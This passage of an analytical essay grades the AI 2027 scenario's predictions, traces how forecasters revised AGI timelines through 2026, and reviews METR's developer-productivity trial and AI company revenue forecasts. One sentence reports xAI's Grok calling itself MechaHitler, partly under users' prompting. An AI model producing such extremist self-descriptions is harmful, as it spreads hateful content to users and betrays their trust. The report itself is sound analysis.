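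AI 2027's prediction about agents was useful because it specified which kind people would adopt first. The scenario also predicted that agents would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice. Its authors later called this broadly accurate, though coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than they expected. The scenario was less accurate about how people would use agents. It described programmers instructing them through workplace chat programs such as Slack and Teams, but the authors did not see especially much of this.

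Some correct predictions were easy to make. AI 2027 describes companies writing documents that set out how their models should behave, which the authors admit companies were already doing in April 2025. Other predictions were too vague to grade reliably. The scenario has OpenBrain updating its models "frequently". One reader took this to mean every day or week and gave the prediction a B or B-minus. The authors replied that the daily updates in their scenario come in early 2027.

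AI 2027 also had clear misses. In the story, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors put the real lead at zero to two months. They had also predicted that AI systems in ordinary use would not behave as badly as some had in 2023 and 2024. They said a possible counterexample was when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, though users' prompts were partly responsible and the prediction covered only unprompted behaviour.

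Readers raised two further problems in the comments. One observed that companies were releasing their best coding agents within about a month, while the story had led him to expect a much longer period of secret use. The AI Futures Project, which answered some of the comments, agreed and said it had forgotten to include this. Another reader noticed that a graph published with the story seemed to give Agent-1 an 80% time horizon of between a working week and a month. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at the end of 2025 was 27 minutes, and a working week is about 90 times as long. If the graph showed the ability intended for Agent-1, the story's description of Agent-1 is too loose to distinguish between these two levels, and its apparent success would be little evidence of whether AI was on schedule.

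### The August 2026 regrading

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to about 75%, with a range of 70 to 90% depending on the choice of measures and average. The project had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the badly missed SWE-bench one, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. It had also begun to estimate uplift separately for public models and those that companies use internally. Replacing old predictions with newer ones makes sense, but because the two percentages come from different sets of predictions, the increase does not necessarily mean that AI progress had sped up.

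The largest numerical miss was public salience, or how prominent AI is in people's minds. The chosen survey showed no increase, although the authors thought AI had become much more prominent over the previous year. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) trusted the survey more, because the authors mostly hear from people who are already interested in AI. One author accepted a different criticism, that public awareness does not affect how fast AI improves. It belongs in a score for the scenario but not in an estimate of when automated coders will arrive. The calculated pace would have been higher without it.

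The authors considered the section on early 2026, called "Coding Automation", very accurate. They considered the section on mid-2026 much less accurate. In that section, China creates a central zone for AI at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and gradually brings its leading researchers into one group. The authors thought they would probably have heard if China had combined its AI projects. The scenario's gap of about six months between Chinese and American models was close to their estimate of seven months. But they did not think OpenAI and Anthropic had matched OpenBrain's security at that point in the scenario, which protects against major criminal hacking groups and malicious employees.

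### Other people's scorecards

*Checking in on AI-2027*, from October 2025, concluded that progress was only weeks behind the scenario. In late September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with the prediction of 85% by August. It had also scored 62% on OSWorld, the test of simple computer tasks, below the predicted 65%. Another system scored 70% on OSWorld four days later.

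A delay of weeks can still mean a noticeably slower pace, because the scenario was only six months old. If a result arrives after six months instead of the predicted five, progress is running at 0.83 times the predicted pace. At that pace, an event predicted for 21 months after publication would arrive about four months late.

Commenters also disputed the scores. The 82% on SWE-bench came from running several attempts in parallel and choosing among them with a scoring model. One commenter estimated that even with this method, SWE-bench progress was 33% slower than predicted, and perhaps over 60% slower at the most recent rate. The OSWorld results came from a revised version of the test, so they did not directly test the original prediction. The AI Futures Project graded itself more strictly on SWE-bench than the outside reviewer did, using Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% although the same model had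 scored about 80% with parallel attempts.

The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) covers more of the scenario. In April 2026 its creator, who works on AI adoption in Hamburg and has no connection with the authors, sorted 53 predictions into six groups.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three groups contain 27 predictions, or 51% of the total. The share rises to 61% without the predictions that nobody could test yet, and to 87% without the "emerging" ones as well. The tracker's creator uses the AI Futures Project's grading as a reference where possible, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

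He found that predictions about security and government were coming true early while most predictions about capabilities were late. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. But finding vulnerabilities is also a capability, so the pattern depends partly on how he sorted the predictions.

Whether Mythos was early or late also depends on which passage of the story it is compared with. He compared it with Agent-2, which is almost as good as the best human hackers in early 2027, and concluded that Mythos was about a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compared it with Agent-1, which becomes "a good hacker" as a side effect of its training in late 2025. By that comparison, Mythos was a few months late.

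FutureSearch's forecasters helped write the original timelines forecast but expected slower progress than the story's authors did. In their assessment a year later, they saw many parallels between the story and real events. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to roughly 40 organisations, much as OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from the public. The US defence department signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, while in the story it begins contracting OpenBrain directly in late 2026.

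Some of the parallels are loose. In February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some of its demands. FutureSearch compared this with a passage in which people sympathetic to AI safety lose influence or their jobs, but in the story the government and the leading company work closely together. Reviewers can find parallels in a detailed story even when many of its other details are wrong. FutureSearch acknowledged that it could not measure how many details were right, and it moved its forecast for superhuman coders by only a year, from 2032 to 2031.

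### Turning a pace into a date

The authors convert the pace ratio into a date by assuming that the rest of the story will run at the same speed:

Expected date = April 2025 + (date in the story − April 2025) / pace ratio

They count the automated coder as arriving at the start of 2027 in the story, 21 months after publication.

| Pace ratio | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | March 2028 |
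| 0.65 | December 2027 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 |
| 0.90 | March 2027 |

At 65% of the story's pace, this formula would put the rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. The February 2026 grading also modeled an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff, which moved the period to mid-2028 to mid-2030. The August calculation gave a start date of mid-2027 without a similar correction. The headline start date therefore moved about a year earlier between the two gradings, but the higher ratio accounts for only about four months of that change.

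The formula works especially badly for uplift. A ratio of 0.17 would put the automated coder in 2035. But suppose AI 2027 had the right growth rate and its only error was a starting speedup twice as large as the true one. If the speedup doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimates, it would reach any later level five months behind schedule. The formula treats this fixed delay as permanently slower progress.

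Second Thoughts called uplift the most important part of the forecast, because the scenario's 2027 events depend on AI speeding up AI research. Benchmark scores and data centres can match the scenario's schedule without showing whether that speedup will happen.

If events run at 75% of the scenario's pace until they reach its start of 2027, they will get there in August 2027. The scenario then takes another year to reach superintelligence. If that stage also takes a year in reality, superintelligence will arrive in August 2028. If it takes a fifth as long or five times as long, the range the authors considered plausible, superintelligence will arrive in October 2027 or August 2032. We can't infer from the pace measured so far which is more likely.

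Critics of the scenario often accept much of what it predicts for 2025 and 2026. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* said his expectations about the technology would diverge significantly from the scenario only in 2027, when Agent-2 makes human researchers much less necessary. Accurate predictions for the first two years therefore do little to show who is right about the third. Lifland expects useful evidence to appear before AI reaches that level, but he and Kokotajlo thought it would probably be hard to know by the end of 2026 whether the rapid advance would begin in 2027.

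## How forecasters revised their dates

The AI Futures Project kept publishing new dates while it graded its old ones, and many other forecasters changed theirs too. A forecaster may change a date because she has learned something or because she is correcting an old mistake, and the pattern of her changes gives some evidence of which.

For a fixed event by a fixed date, such as AGI by the end of 2030, good revisions follow a simple rule:

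Probability today = average of the probabilities she expects to hold later

Suppose a forecaster says 30%, and next month's news will move her to either 50% or 20%. Her 30% makes sense only if she gives the rise a one-in-three chance. If she thinks the rise and the fall are equally likely, the average is 35%, so she should say 35% now.

Nobody should be able to predict whether a forecaster's probability will rise or fall on average. If it rises year after year, she is probably reacting too slowly to each piece of news, though luck can also produce such a run. Five moves of equal size, each as likely to go up as down, all go the same way one time in 16.

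Upward and downward revisions don't have to be equally common. If AGI has a 2% chance of arriving each month, its chance of arriving within two years is 38%. After a year without AGI, the chance that it arrives by the same deadline is 22%, having fallen every month. The forecaster hasn't made a mistake, because each month there was also a small chance that AGI would arrive and the forecast would jump to 100%.

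The rule also provides a test for overreaction. If a forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of all later changes in her forecast, up to the day the question resolves, should add up to p(1 − p) on average. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, that is 0.25. Four swings between 30% and 70% already add up to 0.64.

### Why medians move later

Medians don't follow the rule. As with the Metaculus questions, every month without the event can move the median a month later.

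The effect can be larger when the forecast has a long tail. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 in his June 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*. By AGI he meant AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. If 2027 ends without it and he learns nothing else, his median will move to about 2039, the date by which he originally gave AGI a 62.5% chance. Newspapers could then report a five-year delay even though nothing had surprised him. By the same logic, a forecaster whose median stays at the same date for a year has come to expect faster progress than before.

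In the AI Impacts surveys, the combined HLMI date went from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away in December 2024, although only eight years had passed. Slow updating could explain this, but each round had different respondents, and most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six venues instead of two.

Metaculus' median date for weakly general AI has changed direction twice. The last column below converts that date into a probability of arrival by a fixed date, on the rough assumption that the chance of arriving is the same every month.

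| Forecast made | Median | Implied chance by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | October 2042 | 17% |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 71% |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 38% |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 60% |

Between July 2023 and July 2026, the median moved 31 months later. The passage of time alone would explain a slightly larger move, so the shift is not a sign of slow updating. The swings in the forecast are weak evidence of overreaction. The squared changes in probability add up to about 0.45, over three times the 0.14 that a forecaster who starts at 17% should expect, and a calibrated forecaster would reach a total that high at most about a third of the time. Most of the total comes from the year in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

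### The first AI Futures model and its critic

The AI Futures Project explains its revisions in more detail than most forecasters do. The timelines model it published with *AI 2027* extended the trend in METR's time horizons. It allowed for a doubling time of about four months, for each doubling to take less time than the one before, and for AI to speed up AI research.

In 2025 titotal criticized this model in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. titotal wrote that AI 2027 differed from other science fiction because its authors presented it as a forecast based on rigorous modelling, with five research appendices and simulation code. titotal shared the code for the critique's graphs and let the AI 2027 authors respond to the critique. Mowshowitz wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that everyone agreed the critique was of high quality.

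One reason to distrust such a model is that its date depends on the assumed speedup and hardly at all on what METR measured. If each doubling of the horizon takes a fixed percentage less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at one minute or one hour. One reader of titotal's draft concluded that the model reflected its authors' beliefs and would not persuade anyone who had doubted a near-term intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves itself).

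Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted a few mistakes and some poor communication, promised to fix most of them, and paid titotal $500. They did not accept that the criticisms overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. That claim is modest enough to be compatible with a model that has serious faults, but a reader could have reached it without the model.

The model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland chose a median of 2030 to allow for errors in it that he had not found. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had chosen the later date.

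### The model since December 2025

The group's newer model simulates the growth of effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI system, adjusted for better methods. If a new method reaches the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, effective compute rises tenfold on the same chips. In the model, computing power, human researchers and AI systems together increase effective compute. As it grows, AI does more of the coding, which speeds up research and increases effective compute further.

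To get a date from this, the forecasters have to decide how much effective compute an automated coder needs. At first they chose the time horizon that an automated coder would have and calculated the effective compute at which the trend reached it. In August 2026 they added two other methods, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes.

The uplift method starts from how much AI speeds up coding now and how fast that speedup is growing. In the model, these two numbers determine how the share of coding tasks that AI can automate rises with effective compute, and so when AI can do all of them. The revenue method extrapolates the relation between the Epoch Capabilities Index and the leading company's annualised revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters then guess how much revenue a company with an automated coder would have. Each forecaster combines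 the three results using his own weights, and they give the uplift result the most weight.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, although he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. The agreement is weaker support for that date than it looks, because all three methods use the same projection of effective compute and an error in it would move all three dates. The group also admits that its members may have unconsciously chosen inputs that fitted their existing views.

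### Later dates in 2025, earlier dates in 2026

The medians in this table refer to several milestones, and the superhuman AI researcher is harder to reach than the automated coder.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
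| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in early 2025, after the releases of Grok 3 and GPT-4.5. METR's first time-horizon graph then slightly relieved him. By December his forecast had moved much later than the table suggests. He now expected even the automated coder, an earlier step, only in late 2029.

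He said on X that progress had been somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, and gave 2030 as a rough new guess, according to tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*. In the Japanese trade press, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gave the model's representative dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The article attributed the later dates to physical limits such as shortages of electricity and chips, which the new model included in more detail. It also described the change as a delay of about four years, but the group objects to comparing a scenario with a model's output in this way.

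In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their automated-coder medians about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project had switched to METR's new task set and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both men had assumed that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo now shortened to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

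The faster doubling time probably mattered most. If the time horizon starts at Claude Opus 4.5's 27 minutes and doubles at a constant rate, it needs 13.7 doublings to reach three working years. That takes 75 months at 5.5 months per doubling and 55 months at four. Reducing the requirement to one working year shortens the wait by only another six months. This change is also less convincing, because the same model's results had already contributed to the faster doubling time. An impressive model is a reason to expect an automated coder sooner, but Kokotajlo may have counted some of the same evidence twice.

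The group also cited evidence from outside METR's tests. Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion within nine months of its release, and some company researchers whom the group respects kept predicting that AI research would be automated sooner than the group expected. The group gave these predictions only a little weight because many other researchers expected it to happen later.

### Extrapolating uplift

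In a reply to a comment on the April update, the AI Futures Project had said that a solid trend in uplift would be significantly better evidence than METR's. In August it tried to build one. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so uplift minus 1 is the extra speed that AI adds. If that extra speed doubles every T months, then

Months until the automated coder = T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

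where u is today's uplift and U is the uplift that an automated coder would provide. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for today's uplift, 20 for the automated coder's and five months for the doubling time. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028.

Each of these inputs is uncertain. The table changes one at a time to another figure that *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions.

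| Changed input | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, the bottom of that range | April 2030 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated coder's uplift is 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |

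METR thought its study underestimated uplift because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

The doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who first reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, one of 4. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. However, the second survey, in April, followed the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Correcting for this gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thought growth was slower.

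Employees probably overestimate how much AI speeds them up. If they always exaggerate by the same factor, the estimate of today's speedup is too high, but the doubling time is still correct. If growing enthusiasm made them exaggerate more over those seven months, the doubling time is wrong too.

Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027, six months earlier than this simple calculation gives. The full model lets AI accelerate its own development as it improves, and he moved its date one month earlier because events had closely followed *AI 2027*. Lifland chose a later date than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, who published his own medians for the first time, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

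The August forecasts were also newly conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. The group had been unclear about this before, and some members already assumed it. A forecaster who had previously allowed for government intervention would have given an earlier date in August without learning anything new about AI.

### The November 2026 revision

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a much larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. In less than three months, Lifland had moved his median for the superhuman AI researcher about three years earlier.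 If the new forecast is right, the 2030 median for superhuman coders that he had been glad of in August was much too late.

Their main reason was a report METR had published five days earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had increased the pace of improvement to 1.7 times its historical level. On this measure, progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, which predicted the fastest progress of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

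They then used several methods to forecast the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
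| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures model's runs that match the 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |

The February date is the least trustworthy. To get it, the forecasters ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs in which AI had increased the pace to 1.7 times by November. Under Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one run in 25 meets that condition. When a model gives such a low probability to what happened, the few runs that match may do so for the wrong reasons. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusion.

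In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. METR's tests that November are evidence against this, since its researchers found that none of the evaluations designed by the models were useful. But those models were publicly available, and Anthropic's internal ones may have been better. When the forecasters also required the effect of AI to have been only 1.2-fold in May 2026, their forecasting model gave later dates.

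### Other forecasters

In March 2026, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, said events were at around the 90th percentile of the AI timelines he had held in 2019 and 2021, close to the fast end. He also called timelines of one to four years consistent with existing trends (quoted in Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). In November he gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slowed development, according to Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano attributed his recent change of mind to AI's results on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and to the reporting from METR and Anthropic.

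His one-third estimate is not necessarily more cautious than the AI Futures Project's forecast, because he was forecasting AI much better than humans at almost everything, a harder milestone than a superhuman AI researcher. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), but he was speaking only for himself.

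The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called himself "moderately bearish in the short term" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. By mid-October 2026 he thought systems matching humans in every cognitive field were "a couple years away", according to an interview quoted in Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026). METR's report cannot have caused that change, because it was published three weeks later. In November he predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. This is roughly the same as his October forecast, and much later than the AI Futures Project's.

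Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, changed his dates four months before METR's report. In January 2026 he thought fully automated AI research would be shocking in 2027, imaginable in 2028 and plausible from 2029 or 2030. In July he moved each date about a year earlier. Useful agents had arrived about a year before he expected, and revenue had grown faster than almost anyone had predicted. He also withdrew part of his earlier argument that much of the progress in 2025 came from letting models use more computing power per answer, which would eventually make them too expensive. A Redwood Research analysis had since found that the cost of a successful AI run had stayed at about 3% of the cost of a person doing the task.

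Wiblin still saw a real chance that the most dramatic changes would take until the mid-2030s. Nobody knows how many skills besides coding an AI needs before it can improve itself without help, or how far training on tasks with checkable answers improves its other abilities. Even if a company automated all its researchers, a shortage of computing power might still limit its experiments.

Greenblatt also changed direction. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability of fully automated AI research before 2028, because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress he had considered plausible. In 2026 he revised towards faster progress, partly because, as he wrote in a later post for Redwood Research, more useful AI also speeds up the development of its successors. Evidence of more useful AI therefore raised both his estimate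 of current ability and his expected rate of improvement.

In 2026, these forecasters all moved their dates earlier, but their revisions were far from independent. They read each other's work, and Kokotajlo had adjusted an input to agree better with Greenblatt and Lifland. Several were also responding to the same few models and the same METR report.

### Whether the evidence had been available for months

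The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought most of the November revisions were overdue. "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" he asked. OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing faster internal progress for some time, and he thought METR had mostly confirmed what they said.

His question applies the rule about predictable changes. Suppose a forecaster would move to 55% if METR confirmed the companies' claims and to 10% if it didn't. If she thought confirmation was 70% likely, she should have been at 41.5% before she read the report. If she was at 15%, she must have thought confirmation was only about 11% likely.

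Some of the evidence was already public. Zvi points out that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. Anthropic's figures on automation were also available, and they alone implied a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. The AI Futures Project could have calculated that date without METR.

But its previous forecast dates from 16 August, before that system card. A group that publishes every few months will seem to change its mind suddenly even if its members change theirs a little every week. Well-informed people outside the group were surprised too. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The companies also had commercial reasons to exaggerate, so an outside check was useful even if it only confirmed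 their claims. Mowshowitz is probably right that forecasters should have made part of the revision in September, but wrong to treat METR's answer as obvious in advance.

Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #194* that there had been "too much updating", only part of which made up for earlier slowness to update. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### How far one report should move a forecast

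In August, Lifland put the chance of the automated coder arriving by June 2027 at only 10%, so he probably put the chance of the superhuman AI researcher arriving by the end of that year at 15% or less. A calculation with invented but reasonable numbers shows what it would take to raise the second probability above 50%.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive by the end of 2027. She thinks AI would already be making progress 1.7 times as fast in 60% of the futures in which one arrives by then, and in 6% of the others. If she knew that the speedup was real, she should raise her estimate to 64%. But she knows only that METR's report implies it. If such a report had a 15% chance of appearing without the speedup, she should raise her estimate only to 37%.

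A large revision was therefore justified, but a median in 2027 requires considerable trust in the report. A true acceleration of only 1.3 times would not have surprised METR, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam mentions that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that is only one kind of input.

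The AI Futures Project also had evidence besides METR's report. The methods that rely least on that report gave mid-2028 by extrapolating employees' reports of uplift, and late 2027 by extrapolating Anthropic's automation figures. Those dates are still much earlier than Lifland's previous median of about 2030, although both rely on data from Anthropic. A median around the first half of 2028 would have fitted the public evidence better than one in 2027, but the difference is small compared with the revisions these forecasters had already made in both directions.

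The November forecast can be checked sooner than most. If one forecaster gives the superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 10%, and it does not arrive by then, a reader who had trusted them equally should favour the second by about 69 to 31. This comparison works only if the forecast's condition holds and AI companies do not slow down substantially. If they do, a missed date will be little evidence of whether the forecast was good. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already called for a voluntary slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

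## Forecasts of productivity, revenue and faster AI research

AI models can do well on tests without saving programmers time or earning AI companies much money, so forecasts of how useful AI will be need to be checked separately from forecasts of test scores. Forecasts of usefulness have been both too high and too low. Forecasters expected AI tools to speed up experienced programmers in early 2025, but the tools slowed them down. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue in 2025 and 2026 were too low, and forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research probably were too.

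### METR's trial of software developers

In July 2025, METR published a randomised trial of AI coding tools. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large open-source projects they had contributed to for years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. If developers had chosen for themselves, they would tend to have used AI on the tasks that suit it best, which would make it look more helpful than it is. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

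Before starting, the developers predicted how much AI would change the time they needed. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts.

| | Time per task with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

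The developers expected tasks to take 24% less time with AI than without it, but the tasks took 19% more. That was 57% longer than the developers had predicted and almost twice as long as the economists had predicted.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. The true slowdown may therefore have been small, but even a 2% slowdown is far from every forecast. The developers also knew their projects thoroughly, so AI could help them less than it would help someone new to the code.

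The developers' later estimate is more troubling than their forecast, because they had done the work and still believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time. A developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, so she can't compare the two times. The same problem affects the surveys in which AI companies' employees estimate how much AI speeds them up.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. In a February update, METR (2026) called the trial's results unreliable, mainly because more developers now refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. Developers returning from the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These estimates correspond to working 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast, roughly the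 range the AI Futures Project later used for its low estimates of uplift.

A trial can underestimate the time AI saves if the developers who benefit most refuse to take part. Suppose that AI cuts the time tasks take by 40% for 30 developers out of 100 and by 5% for the other 70. The average saving is 15.5%, but the trial will find only 5% if those 30 refuse. Developers can also lower the estimate by withholding the tasks on which AI would help them most.

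METR thought that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the change, as quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. The interval for returning developers extends to 38% less time, almost exactly what outside experts had predicted for early 2025. Those experts may have correctly predicted the direction of progress but expected it to happen too soon.

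### What AI companies earn

AI companies usually report annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 or the latest quarter's multiplied by four. For a fast-growing company, this figure is much higher than its revenue over the past year. For example, Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.6 billion, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Its revenue in the first three months of 2026 was slightly more than that.

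| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Annualised |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $19 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion | $67 billion |

The figures for the first two quarters come from the document Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public, as reported in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. The filing's figures end in June, so Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* takes the third-quarter figure from Bloomberg, a less official source.

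Respondents to AI Digest's survey forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI found little sign that respondents had confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year. Of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant full-year revenue.

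An outdated starting figure caused a larger error. AI Digest told respondents that the companies' annualised revenue was $4.7 billion, but this included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI had reached about $5.5 billion and Anthropic about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. The median forecast of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth from $4.7 billion. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given almost $22 billion, so the old figure made the forecast too low by a factor of about 1.4. Respondents also underestimated growth by a factor of 1.4, since revenue grew 4.8-fold.

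Revenue growth also sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Forecasters could have anticipated part of this acceleration, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of revenue increased.

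A forecaster who extended OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue trends separately at the end of 2024 would have predicted a combined total of about $28 billion, close to the actual result. That forecast has OpenAI's $5.5 billion growing 3.5-fold and Anthropic's $0.9 billion growing tenfold. Extending the combined total at its 2024 growth rate gives only about $20 billion. However, Anthropic had not been selling its models for long, and few forecasters would have trusted it to grow tenfold again.

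Forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of the year, but they had passed that by July. The July date depends partly on press reports with unnamed sources, though Anthropic's quarterly figures make it plausible. Its $67 billion for the third quarter and the roughly $20 billion that OpenAI had reached at the end of 2025 add up to $87 billion, before counting any growth at OpenAI in 2026.

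*AI 2027* underestimated revenue growth, although it predicted faster progress than occurred on most other measures. It projected that its fictional leading company would have an annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, a little over half of Anthropic's actual figure for that quarter.

Even Anthropic underestimated its own growth. In October 2025 it projected annualised revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion for 2026, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, but its annualised revenue averaged $46 billion in the second quarter of that year. A company may give investors a cautious figure, but a miss this large suggests that private information wouldn't have helped outside forecasters much.

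Extending the latest growth rate can make forecasts too high. Anthropic's revenue rose 2.4-fold between the first and second quarters. Another such rise would have brought it to about $28 billion in the third quarter, but revenue was $16.8 billion. Zvi attributes the slower growth mainly to customers' problems with some of Anthropic's models and to stronger competition from OpenAI.

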